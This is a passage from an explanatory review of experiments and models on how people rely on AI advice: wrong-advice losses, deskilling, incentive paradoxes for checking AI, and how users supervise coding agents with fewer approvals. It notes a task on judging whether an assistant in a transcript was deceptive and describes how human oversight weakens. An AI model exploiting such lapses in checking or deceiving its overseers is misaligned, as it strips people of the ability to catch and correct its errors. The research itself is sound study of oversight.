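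Compared with the unaided baselines, the loss was therefore about 27 points without the time limit and 21 points with it. The hurried participants did worse on every measure, but their loss was smaller because they would have solved fewer puzzles without the AI. The break-even accuracy was about 44% without the limit and 35% with it. These figures are rough, because people chose how much to use the chatbot and the baselines come from everyone, but they suggest that a loss measured with generous time may overstate the loss for people who would be rushed without the AI.

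The bonus and feedback increased the error-induced loss from 11.7 points to 18.7. Participants who received them rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42% of the time, up from 20%, and their accuracy on those puzzles rose by 15 points, but unaided accuracy rose by 22. Shaw and Nave conclude that motivation and feedback reduce cognitive surrender without eliminating it. If the chatbot was right half the time, it raised the accuracy of people without a bonus by about 7 points and lowered that of people with one by about 1.

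The increase in the loss could be due to chance, since each participant solved only one puzzle without the chatbot and the standard error of the increase is about 5 points. Still, there is no sign that the loss shrank. Overreliance fell and people made better decisions, but they would have made better decisions without the chatbot too. The experiment combined the money with the feedback, so we can't tell which worked.

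### Why some losses were small

How far scores can fall depends largely on which questions a study uses. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini's two suggested answers only on the questions where the model was least confident, roughly the bottom tenth in most categories. The suggestions added 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right. When it was wrong, they added an insignificant 5.3 points, and the unaided score was 19%, so it could not have fallen far.

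When the model showed two answers, the second could be right even if its preferred answer was wrong, so participants could still see the correct answer. This probably helped less than it could have, because Xu and colleagues found that people tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second even when it was correct. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave only one answer, so when that answer was wrong, it offered no correct alternative.

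The full set of 952 test questions gives a better idea of how much people could have lost. GPT-5-mini answered 69% of them correctly. On another 8.9%, the model was wrong but the majority of unaided participants were right. That is about 29% of the model's errors, and wrong advice could have made people lose at most that share. Nobody measured how much they would have lost, because the two-answer help covered only the low-confidence questions. The model's confident errors may be the most likely to mislead people, and this experiment mostly left them out.

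The law students who checked debt-collection cases had much more accuracy to lose, because those working unaided were right on 78% to 97% of cases, depending on the legal requirement. Students with an assistant still caught most of its errors, and on six of the seven requirements they scored higher than both the unaided students and the assistant alone.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
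|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

People working with the assistant scored 1 to 3 points higher than the assistant alone, a difference that could be chance. But even matching the assistant is better than the usual result. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people made decisions with an AI that was better than they were, they did worse on average than the AI alone.

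The likely explanation is that students could check the assistant quickly. Worledge and colleagues designed it to find relevant passages in the filings and then write its recommendation from them. Each recommendation came with quotations or tables highlighted in the original document. If the assistant stated that the last payment was in December 2022, the student could read the sentence that gave the date instead of searching for it in a file of about 55 pages.

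Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which free-form explanations increased reliance on wrong advice, while explanations that let people verify an answer reduced it. That may be why explanations made no difference on average in the meta-analysis, which pools both kinds. However, the study with law students did not test the assistant without quotations. The students also had 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes for each case, any of which might have helped them catch errors.

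The assisted students' improvement also came more from fewer false alarms than from finding more defects. Of the 19 reviewed cases with a defective address, unaided students caught 13 and assisted students caught 12. The one-case difference is not statistically meaningful, but it shows how a gain in accuracy can hide what happens to the rare cases that matter most. Assisted students did far better at checking whether the request matched the complaint, catching 17 of 18 defects, compared with 11 for unaided students.

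People also lose little when they are skilled and answer first. In the tournaments in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams of experienced trivia players chose an answer, saw answers from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion 1.7% of the time and missed a correct suggestion 3.9% of the time. The players had seen the AI systems make mistakes, knew that wrong answers would lose them points, and could argue with their teammates, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants worked alone with a chatbot they had never used.

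Answering first does not protect a team when an AI shares its mistake. When one of the two AI systems repeated a team's wrong answer, apparently confirming it independently, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. The systems' stated confidence was little help, since choosing the more confident side in a disagreement worked about as well as guessing.

### Recommendations, passages and parts of a task

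Automation research predicted that wrong recommendations would harm people more than wrong information. If so, it should be safer for an AI to do part of a task and leave people to reach the answer. Nielsen and colleagues (2024), as described by Worledge and colleagues, tested two such forms of help with 206 law students. Highlighting the important passages of a legal complaint cut the students' time by 30% with no measurable drop in quality, while an AI summary alone improved neither speed nor quality. The experiment supports help that directs people to the evidence, but it did not compare correct and incorrect help.

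Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones and answer them. The model referred those where its confidence was below 80% to people, then combined everything into a final answer. For questions about long texts, this raised accuracy from 35% unaided to 54%. For difficult science questions, it lowered accuracy from 36% to 17%, though there were only 12 of these questions.

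On questions about whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously, unaided people were right in about half of their judgments, and the combined system was right in none. The model had split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never asked anyone whether the assistant was being deceptive, so the participants had no opportunity to report deception they could have spotted.

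The size of this failure, on only 17 questions, doesn't contradict the automation researchers' prediction, because the AI, besides providing information, chose which questions people saw and wrote the final answer. Someone who answers small questions partway through a process may seem heavily involved but have less control than someone who can reject a finished recommendation. Testing the prediction would require giving one group wrong information and another a wrong recommendation on the same task, and none of these studies did that.

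### Combining judgments without showing the AI's answer

A more radical way to prevent people from following wrong advice is not to show it to them. *Beyond AI advice* compares the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer and then decides, with a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and the AI answer separately. If they agree, that answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

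If everyone's errors are independent and both people are right with probability p, the tree's gain when the AI is right equals its loss when the AI is wrong. When the AI is right, the tree gives the right answer if the first person agrees with the AI, or if the first person is wrong and the second is right. The chance of that is p + (1 − p)p, so the gain over one person is p(1 − p). When the AI is wrong, both people must be right, which has a chance of p², so the loss is p − p², or p(1 − p). For people who are right 70% of the time, both the gain and the loss are 21 points, and the tree breaks even when the AI is right 50% of the time.

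The researchers tested this on ten datasets of real decisions, with more than 41,000 human judgments on skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfake videos, fake hotel reviews and other tasks. They built the trees by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI. The table compares both arrangements with one person working unaided.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
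| Person sees the AI's advice | +5.5 points | −5.3 points | 49% |
| Separate judgments, second person breaks ties | +15.9 | −17.2 | 52% |

The tree therefore had about three times the loss of ordinary advice. Overreliance cannot explain this, because nobody had seen the AI's answer. The loss arose because the procedure counts the AI's answer as a vote, and because people and the AI often make the same mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person agreed with the first only 47% of the time. Error-induced loss thus depends on the whole procedure, and a large loss does not prove that anybody was careless.

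The tree still did better overall, by 4.45 points on average, because the AI was right on 77% of cases. People who saw the advice were too reluctant to use it. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong. Based on the gains and losses in the table, the tree should beat ordinary advice whenever the AI is right on more than about 53% of cases.

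The tree has one advantage in this comparison, which is that it uses more human work. A second person had to judge 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, while ordinary advice needed only one person. The weakest third of participants gained most from the tree, 8 points more than from advice, partly because a second person, who was often more skilled, stepped in. On fake hotel reviews, the tree did worse than some versions of advice with explanations. Unaided people were right only 51% of the time on that task and made poor tiebreakers.

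The trees were also reconstructed from existing data. In a working clinic, the second doctor would know that the first had disagreed with the AI, and might behave differently from someone judging the case afresh. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study is somewhat reassuring because its separate readings also did better than the usual two radiologists in practice.

Separate judgments add much less when the AI is far better than the people. Xu and colleagues tried to send each question to either GPT-5-mini or the unaided participants, depending on how confident each was. The best method was right on 69.3% of questions, against 68.9% for the model alone. Always choosing correctly between the two would have raised the score to about 78%. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did not help identify the questions that people should have answered.

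### After ten minutes with an AI

The older research also predicted that people would do worse unaided after losing their automation. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked on a series of problems, and a randomly chosen group could use GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone.

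| Last three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used the AI solved fewer problems in every experiment, but the first experiment exaggerates the difference. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the unaided group but kept weak participants who had copied answers from the AI. In the second experiment, they instead based exclusions on a short test taken before the AI appeared. They also gave the unaided group a sidebar that later disappeared, so that both groups were interrupted. The gap fell from 16 points in the first experiment to 6 in the second.

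Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers interpret skipping as a lack of persistence. The difference in skipping was statistically significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second. Skipping is only part of the explanation, because people who had used AI also solved a share of their attempted problems that was roughly 4 to 11 percentage points lower.

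It is less clear that the AI made people worse at anything they could already do. The unaided group had just practiced up to 12 fraction problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake. Anyone who copied answers had missed that practice, so part of the gap may come from what they didn't learn. This resembles Anthropic's experiment with programmers who learned a new library. The explanation fits the reading experiment less well, because five questions offer little practice in reading comprehension. People in that experiment may instead have become unwilling to make the effort after the AI gave them answers.

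The form of help seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who reported using it mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the AI. But participants chose how to use it. The few in the AI group who never opened it solved 89%, 12 percentage points more than the unaided group, although both had worked without help. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and the people who asked for answers may have been less so. Only an experiment that randomly gives some people hints and others answers could separate the effect of the help from these differences between people.

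As with the programmers, the AI's help was correct, so these losses are not error-induced, though they could make later errors harder to catch. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and participants' pay did not depend on their answers. The results show that a brief session can change what people do in the next few minutes, but not whether the effect grows with months of use or disappears by the next day.

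### Doctors after months of AI use

Evidence from working professionals covers a longer period but is harder to interpret. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers, before and after the centers introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

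The 6-point fall is about a fifth of the original rate, and the doctors were experienced. If the AI caused it, using AI on some days made the doctors worse at searching on days without it. Shaw and Nave cite the study as an example of how repeated deference to an AI can erode unaided skill, but the study measured how often doctors found adenomas, not whether they had deferred to the AI.

The study compared two periods and had no comparison group of similar doctors who never received the AI, so other changes between the periods, such as a heavier workload or lower-risk patients, could also have reduced the detection rate. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not adjust for everything. Liu and colleagues point to this weakness when they describe earlier evidence of lost skill as largely correlational.

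Even if AI caused the fall, lost skill is only one possible explanation. Doctors used to a screen that marks suspicious areas may search less actively when the marks are absent, and might recover after a few days without them, whereas lost skill would take practice to restore. The study compared two three-month periods, so it cannot show which happened or whether detection would keep falling with longer use.

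## Whether better AI lowers human effort and enlarges the loss

The colonoscopy study compared the same doctors before and after one AI arrived. AI assistants keep improving, and a common worry is that each improvement makes their users more careless. That worry combines three claims:

- People check less as the AI improves.
- Each remaining error does more damage, because people catch fewer of them.
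- The AI's errors do more damage in total.

Even if people check a better AI's work less and each error does more damage, the total loss may not grow, because a better AI also makes fewer errors.

### Why total damage can fall while each error costs more

Suppose a person gets 70% of cases right alone, and an assistant that is right on 80% of cases lowers their accuracy by 30 points on the cases it gets wrong. In 100 cases the assistant makes 20 errors, so the person loses 20 × 0.3, or 6, correct answers. Now suppose a new assistant is right on 95% of cases and the person stops checking altogether. Their accuracy on the cases it gets wrong then falls by the full 70 points, more than twice as much as before. But the new assistant makes only five errors in 100 cases, so the person loses 5 × 0.7, or 3.5, correct answers.

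In general, the errors cost (1 − r)L per case, and L can't exceed the unaided baseline. That puts a ceiling on the total.

| AI right on | Errors in 100 cases | Answers lost if the person accepts every error | Loss per error that would cost 6 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 30 points |
| 85% | 15 | 10.5 | 40 points |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 60 points |
| 95% | 5 | 3.5 | 120 points (impossible) |
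| 99% | 1 | 0.7 | 600 points (impossible) |

The total loss can therefore grow as the AI's accuracy improves from 80% to about 91%, if people's checking declines fast enough. Above about 91%, the loss must be smaller than it was at 80%, even if nobody checks. In Dell'Acqua's model, recruiters' accuracy similarly falls with a middling AI and recovers with a very good one.

This arithmetic treats every error as equally harmful. If the 95% assistant's errors are more than about 1.7 times as harmful as the 80% assistant's, total harm increases. That could happen if developers remove common, minor mistakes first. An assistant that drafts contracts might stop misspelling names but still occasionally leave out a liability clause.

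It also treats each user separately, although many people use the same AI and so meet the same errors. If two people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, at least one of them is right 91% of the time. If both accept the same wrong answer from the AI, that chance falls to zero, a loss of 91 points, compared with 70 for one person alone. Shared errors can also concentrate the harm. For example, if a coding assistant repeats one flaw in a thousand programs, a single attacker can use it to break into all of them.

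The size of the loss also depends on how many people would have solved the cases the AI gets wrong. If the 95% assistant fails only on cases that everyone solves alone, accepting its five errors loses 5 correct answers instead of 3.5, which is still less than 6. For a 90% assistant, the loss rises from 7 to 10. But an AI's errors may also fall on questions that people find hard. On the questions that Xu and colleagues used, most unaided people were right on only about 29% of those that GPT-5-mini got wrong. If an improving AI keeps failing on such questions, few correct answers are lost even when everyone accepts its errors.

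### What it costs to pay someone to check

People might check an AI less as it improves, even without laziness or misplaced trust. Wharton School professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that as an AI becomes more reliable, an employer has to pay more to get people to check it. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

In the simplest version, a worker reviews an AI's answers, and each careful review costs the worker $1 of effort. The employer can see whether the final answer is right but not whether the worker checked it, and pays a reward for each right answer. A worker who checks always earns the reward. Skipping the check saves $1 but loses the reward whenever the AI is wrong. To make checking worthwhile, the reward must be at least $1 divided by the AI's error rate, which is $10 when the AI errs on 10% of cases and $100 when it errs on 1%. The employer must pay that reward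 for every right answer, including those the AI got right by itself.

The employer will often refuse to pay for checking. If the AI errs on 1% of cases, a $1 check is worth making when an error costs more than $100. But an employer who pays $100 per case to prevent one error in a hundred comes out ahead only when an error costs more than $10,000. Errors that cost between $100 and $10,000 are therefore worth catching, but nobody catches them. At a 10% error rate, this range shrinks to between $10 and $100.

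Bastani and Cachon's own result has the same form, with payments that grow in inverse proportion to the error rate. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general theorem that includes it as a special case. Their worker chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1. More effort costs more, at a rising rate, and catches an AI error with probability q(e), which rises with diminishing returns. If the AI errs with probability p, the final answer is right with probability

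1 − p(1 − q(e)).

If pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers, keeping effort above a fixed level costs the employer at least C/p per task, where p is the AI's error rate and C depends on the effort level. Under more elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for a perfect month, the minimum payment still grows at least in proportion to log(1/p), so it has no upper limit as the error rate approaches zero. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, log(1/p) doubles, while C/p grows tenfold.

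The theorem assumes that the worker cares only about pay and effort, knows the AI's error rate exactly, and never spoils a right answer by checking it. It also assumes that pay can never be negative, and much of the paradox depends on this. If an employer could fine a worker $100 for each missed error, the worker would check the output of an AI that errs 1% of the time for little more than the $1 that checking costs. Few employers can impose such fines, but a doctor who misses a cancer may be sued, and a programmer who misses a bug may lose a job. The paradox should therefore be weaker in professions with heavy penalties for mistakes than in piecework.

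Real people also check more than this worker would. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with a perfect AI still took as long as people working alone. Pay may matter too, since Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong advice when they had a bonus and feedback. But their chatbot was wrong on about half of the puzzles, so participants could easily lose the bonus by not checking. The experiment doesn't show whether the same incentives would work when errors are very rare, as in the paradox. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, in *When Thinking Pays Off*, also attribute part of people's overreliance on AI to the usual ways of rewarding them.

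According to an article in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business publication, the paradox leaves a firm with three unattractive choices. It can limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The article suggests that the paradox helps explain why many AI projects stall after early success, but gives no data on this.

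The article's most practical advice is to prefer an AI whose weaknesses are predictable. Suppose an AI errs on 1% of invoices, all of them among the 2% in a foreign currency. It is then wrong on half of the foreign invoices, so a reward of $2 is enough to get someone to check one, and the rest need no checking. If the same number of errors were scattered at random, it would take a reward of $100 to get someone to check each invoice. Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest that people can cope with an odd pattern of failures if they can see what it is.

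Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The employer secretly replaces the AI's output with a wrong answer on a small share of tasks and pays a bonus to anyone who corrects it. If the share is 5% and checking costs the worker $1, a $20 bonus is enough to make checking worthwhile. The bonus costs the employer an average of $1 per task, however good the AI is, because the worker's chance of earning it no longer depends on the AI's own mistakes. Someone has to know the right answers to the planted tasks, and the scheme fails if workers can recognize those tasks.

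Yin and colleagues calculate that their full method could cut the cost of collecting data by about 80% for an opinion survey and 70% for a protein dataset. They assumed that workers would respond to bonuses as the theory predicts, so these savings are not evidence that planted errors keep real people alert. A worker who knows that some errors are planted might stop trusting the AI, as Bainbridge feared, or might check more.

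### Workers who misjudge the AI

The contracting paradox assumes that workers know how often the AI fails. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, examine what happens when they don't. In their model, a worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker spends t hours reviewing and correcting the result. The project succeeds with probability

1 − e^(−a − t),

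where a is the AI's capability. The AI alone would succeed with probability 1 − e^(−a). Shorter reviews leave time for more projects, and the worker chooses t to complete as many successful projects as possible.

The table below applies this model to 100 hours of work in which each project takes an hour to set up. One worker judges the AI's capability a correctly, and the other believes it is 2.3 times its true value.

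| AI alone succeeds on | Accurate worker: successes | Accurate worker: failures | Overestimating worker believes the AI succeeds on | Overestimating worker: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 15 | 0% | 32 |
| 18% | 35 | 19 | 37% | 33 |
| 26% | 37 | 22 | 50% | 26 |
| 39% | 42 | 31 | 68% | 39 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 80% | 50 |

A worker who judges the AI correctly reviews less as it improves and always completes more successful projects, which Qi and Wang prove in general. A worker who overestimates the AI stops reviewing too soon. With an AI that succeeds on 26% of projects, this worker completes fewer successful projects than someone with no AI, and fewer than with one that succeeds on 18%. A worker who underestimates the AI still benefits from each improvement, but less than they could.

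Even the accurate worker fails at more projects as the AI improves, from 15 to 50 per 100 hours, because hurrying through more projects produces more successes. In Qi and Wang's model a failed project earns nothing but does no harm, so rising output counts as pure benefit. If each failure were a faulty medical report or an insecure program, the same behavior could make things worse overall. In Dell'Acqua's model, recruiters' accuracy can fall even though they know exactly how good the AI is. This seems to contradict Qi and Wang's model because Dell'Acqua measures accuracy on a fixed set of applications, while Qi and Wang count successes in a fixed number of hours.

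Qi and Wang also consider a firm that pays for the AI each time a worker uses it. The firm wants workers to review each project more thoroughly than they would choose to, so workers who slightly underestimate the AI can raise the firm's profit. Workers who overestimate it lower profit because projects fail and because the firm pays to run the AI on more projects.

Qi and Wang think such mistakes would persist even with experience, partly because models change every few months and perform differently on different tasks. They also cite a theoretical study by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people learn whether a machine was right only when they follow its advice, so they may never gather enough evidence to judge it. Rare errors also make learning slow. An AI that is right 95% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly, which could easily persuade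 a user that it hardly ever fails.

### Fact-checkers and a confident AI

The theories show that less effort can lower performance, but not how much people actually reduce their effort. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) measures this in a fact-checking experiment. In it, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements from a database of true and false claims about subjects on Wikipedia. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, and they could also search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a better chance in a $20 lottery for accurate probability estimates. They learned the right answer after each statement.

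The probabilities were calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements to which the AI gave 80% were true. GPT-4o's raw probabilities were not calibrated, so the researchers adjusted them using statements whose answers they knew. A probability near 0 or 100% was therefore a reliable sign that the AI was right.

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it rated the statement 50% likely to be true. Other measures of effort, such as how often participants clicked the search link, fell similarly. The AI's confidence caused this drop in effort within a single experiment, without a change of model.

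More informative AI predictions raised accuracy even though participants spent less time checking. When the AI gave a statement a 50% probability, participants were right 62% of the time. For groups of statements where the AI's average probability was 24% or 81%, the researchers predicted that participants would be right 73% and 79% of the time, respectively. In this setting, participants cut their effort too little to lower accuracy, whereas in Dell'Acqua's theory the lost effort does lower it. Participants had two advantages over Dell'Acqua's recruiters, since they saw how confident the AI was about each statement and received feedback throughout.

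The larger problem was that people used confident predictions too little. Whenever the AI put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, participants would have done better by following it. Overall they were right on 73.5% of statements, almost the same as the 73.3% the AI would have scored alone. The researchers attribute this mostly to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. According to the researchers' model of how participants combined the two judgments, people gave the AI about the right weight but trusted their own opinions too much. The radiologists in the earlier chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, had given the AI too little weight. Trying to increase trust in AI would therefore be the wrong remedy for these fact-checkers.

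From these results, the researchers calculated how accurate different divisions of work would be.

| Division of work | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 67.3% |
| People decide, with a three-level signal from the AI | 73.2% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide, with the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% |
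| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1% |

A second experiment tested five of these arrangements (all except the one in which the AI decides everything) with new participants. Each result came within 1.6 points of the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about and giving people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's probability on those uncertain cases adds almost nothing. The analysis of chest X-rays had led to a similar conclusion.

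This division also eases the contracting paradox, though the researchers did not design it for that purpose. People see only statements on which the AI's better guess is wrong between 31% and 50% of the time, so the errors they are looking for are never rare. At a 40% error rate, a reward of $2.50 is enough to make a $1 check worthwhile. But nobody checks the confident answers, and an answer the AI gives with 70% confidence is still wrong three times in ten. Automating such answers raises average accuracy, but a hospital might not accept that error rate for a cancer diagnosis. The scheme also works only if the AI's confidence is reliable. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence could not be used to sort cases.

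The researchers also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best division would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller one than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The researchers did not run a new experiment, but assumed that people would respond to a given probability as they had in 2024. The estimate therefore leaves out any change in people's habits after months of using a more reliable AI.

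### How people supervise coding agents

Company records of coding agent use provide evidence on those habits, because people use these agents for months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, its coding agent. By default the agent asks the user to approve each action, but the user can let it act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions allowed this in about 20% of their sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

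However, experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work). Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. This is a reasonable reading, but the higher interruption rate does not show that they catch more errors in total, because users who approve each step can stop a bad action by refusing it and so have less need to interrupt.

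The same caution applies to figures from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, but the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, so people also had less reason to intervene. If the agent's errors fell by more than interventions did (39%), people may have caught a larger share of them than before. The data do not include errors that nobody noticed, which are the ones that matter for this question.

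Experience and skill are also hard to separate in such records, because people who find an agent unreliable may stop using it before they reach 750 sessions. Anthropic drew its evidence from its own products and used its model Claude to classify much of what the agents and users did. The company notes that it can't see checks customers later make in their own systems.

People supervised agents less on more complex tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that estimate is right, people could undo most of the errors they missed, provided someone discovered them.

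Before their experiment with planted coding defects, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, four working professionals and eight students. Several said they checked less after a run of good results. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they scrolled through YouTube while an agent worked, or tested a few functions of a finished program without reading its code.

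People could interact with the agent a lot without paying close attention. One participant described long exchanges made up mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had not worked. Some people had deliberately stopped checking. Others realized they had stopped only when something went visibly wrong. One had accepted an AI's citation of an article that did not exist, and said that discovering this "snapped me out of it".

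These interviews can't show how common such lapses are, because the researchers asked people to recall times when they had accepted AI output without careful evaluation. But some users did connect their lapses with the AI's success, as the theories predict.

The requests for approval may wear people down. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. They argue that prolonged use of agents damages the abilities that supervision requires, and they recommend deliberate pauses in the software, rotating supervisors, and training people to recognize their own fatigue. Their position paper extends older research on automation to agents and does not test these remedies. Experienced Claude Code users who turn off the requests may be responding to the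 same fatigue.

People who turn off approvals can still supervise an agent in other ways. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes setting an agent's limits before it starts, watching while it works, and reconstructing afterward what it did. It concludes that each is necessary but not sufficient. A supervisor needs to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, be able to control it, and step in before small mistakes become serious. By that standard, a count of interruptions measures only one part of supervision.

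### When checking less is sensible

People who check less may be making a good decision. Interview participants described weighing the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. One said they would not use the AI's output directly for high-priority tasks. Collins made a similar point about Dell'Acqua's recruiters who used the 85%-accurate AI.

Skipping checks makes sense when errors are rare and do little harm. If an AI errs once in a hundred cases and a check costs $1, checking every case costs $100 for each error caught, which is too much to spend on a typing mistake in an internal memo. An experiment that counts the accepted error as overreliance does not account for the 99 checks that the person sensibly skipped.

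But the error often harms someone other than the person who saves the effort. A doctor who spends less time on each scan may see more patients, while the patient whose cancer is missed bears most of the harm. In the contracting example, everyone behaves sensibly and the errors that cost between $100 and $10,000 still get through. People may also misjudge how rare the errors are, like the overestimating worker in Qi and Wang's model, or apply an impression from easy tasks to hard ones.

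Skipped checks can also have a cost that appears only later. *The Institutional Window*, a 2026 paper on keeping people able to work without AI, models a person's skill as something that grows when they diagnose an AI failure and fades when they leave a case to the machine. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives the smallest share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill as

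h = γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the skill that a person gains from each failure they diagnose, and γ is the skill lost on each case left to the machine.

If one diagnosed failure makes up for ten cases left to the AI, people must work through half of all cases when the AI fails on 10% of them. When it fails on 1%, they must work through 91%, because they encounter fewer failures to learn from. For radiologists, the paper puts the required share at more than 90%.

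That figure depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from working through a case that the AI got right. The paper shows that if such cases do teach something, the required share still rises as the AI improves, but the rise can be small. If a correct case teaches half as much as a failure, the required share in the same example goes from about 15% to 17%. Reading an ordinary scan without help is surely some practice, so this weaker assumption seems closer to the truth. Bainbridge's old worry about operators who never practice remains, but it need not become much worse as the AI improves.

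### Accuracy above 90%

The most important evidence on how the loss changes as AI improves would come from experiments that compare assistants at, say, 90%, 95% and 99% accuracy, because many assistants now work in that range on routine tasks. The experiments with radiologists, recruiters, consultants and programmers do not make this comparison. Dell'Acqua's two imperfect AIs were both less than 90% accurate, and his perfect one made no errors that participants could miss. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky varied the AI's confidence from case to case, but every participant used the same AI.

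The closest evidence is older and concerns instruments rather than advice. Bailey and Scerbo found that very reliable displays impaired monitoring, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no such effect at reliabilities below 90%. The discrepancy could reflect a sharp drop in vigilance at very high reliability or a difference between the two experiments' tasks.

An experiment with an AI that is 99% accurate takes a lot of participants' time because the AI makes so few errors. To detect a 10-point difference between two groups in how often they accept the same wrong answer, researchers would need roughly 400 people in each group if everyone saw one error. In the 99% group, each person would have to judge about 100 cases to see one, which takes 78 minutes at the fact-checkers' average speed of 47 seconds per case. Researchers can shorten the session by planting more errors, but participants would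 then be working with an AI that is less than 99% accurate.
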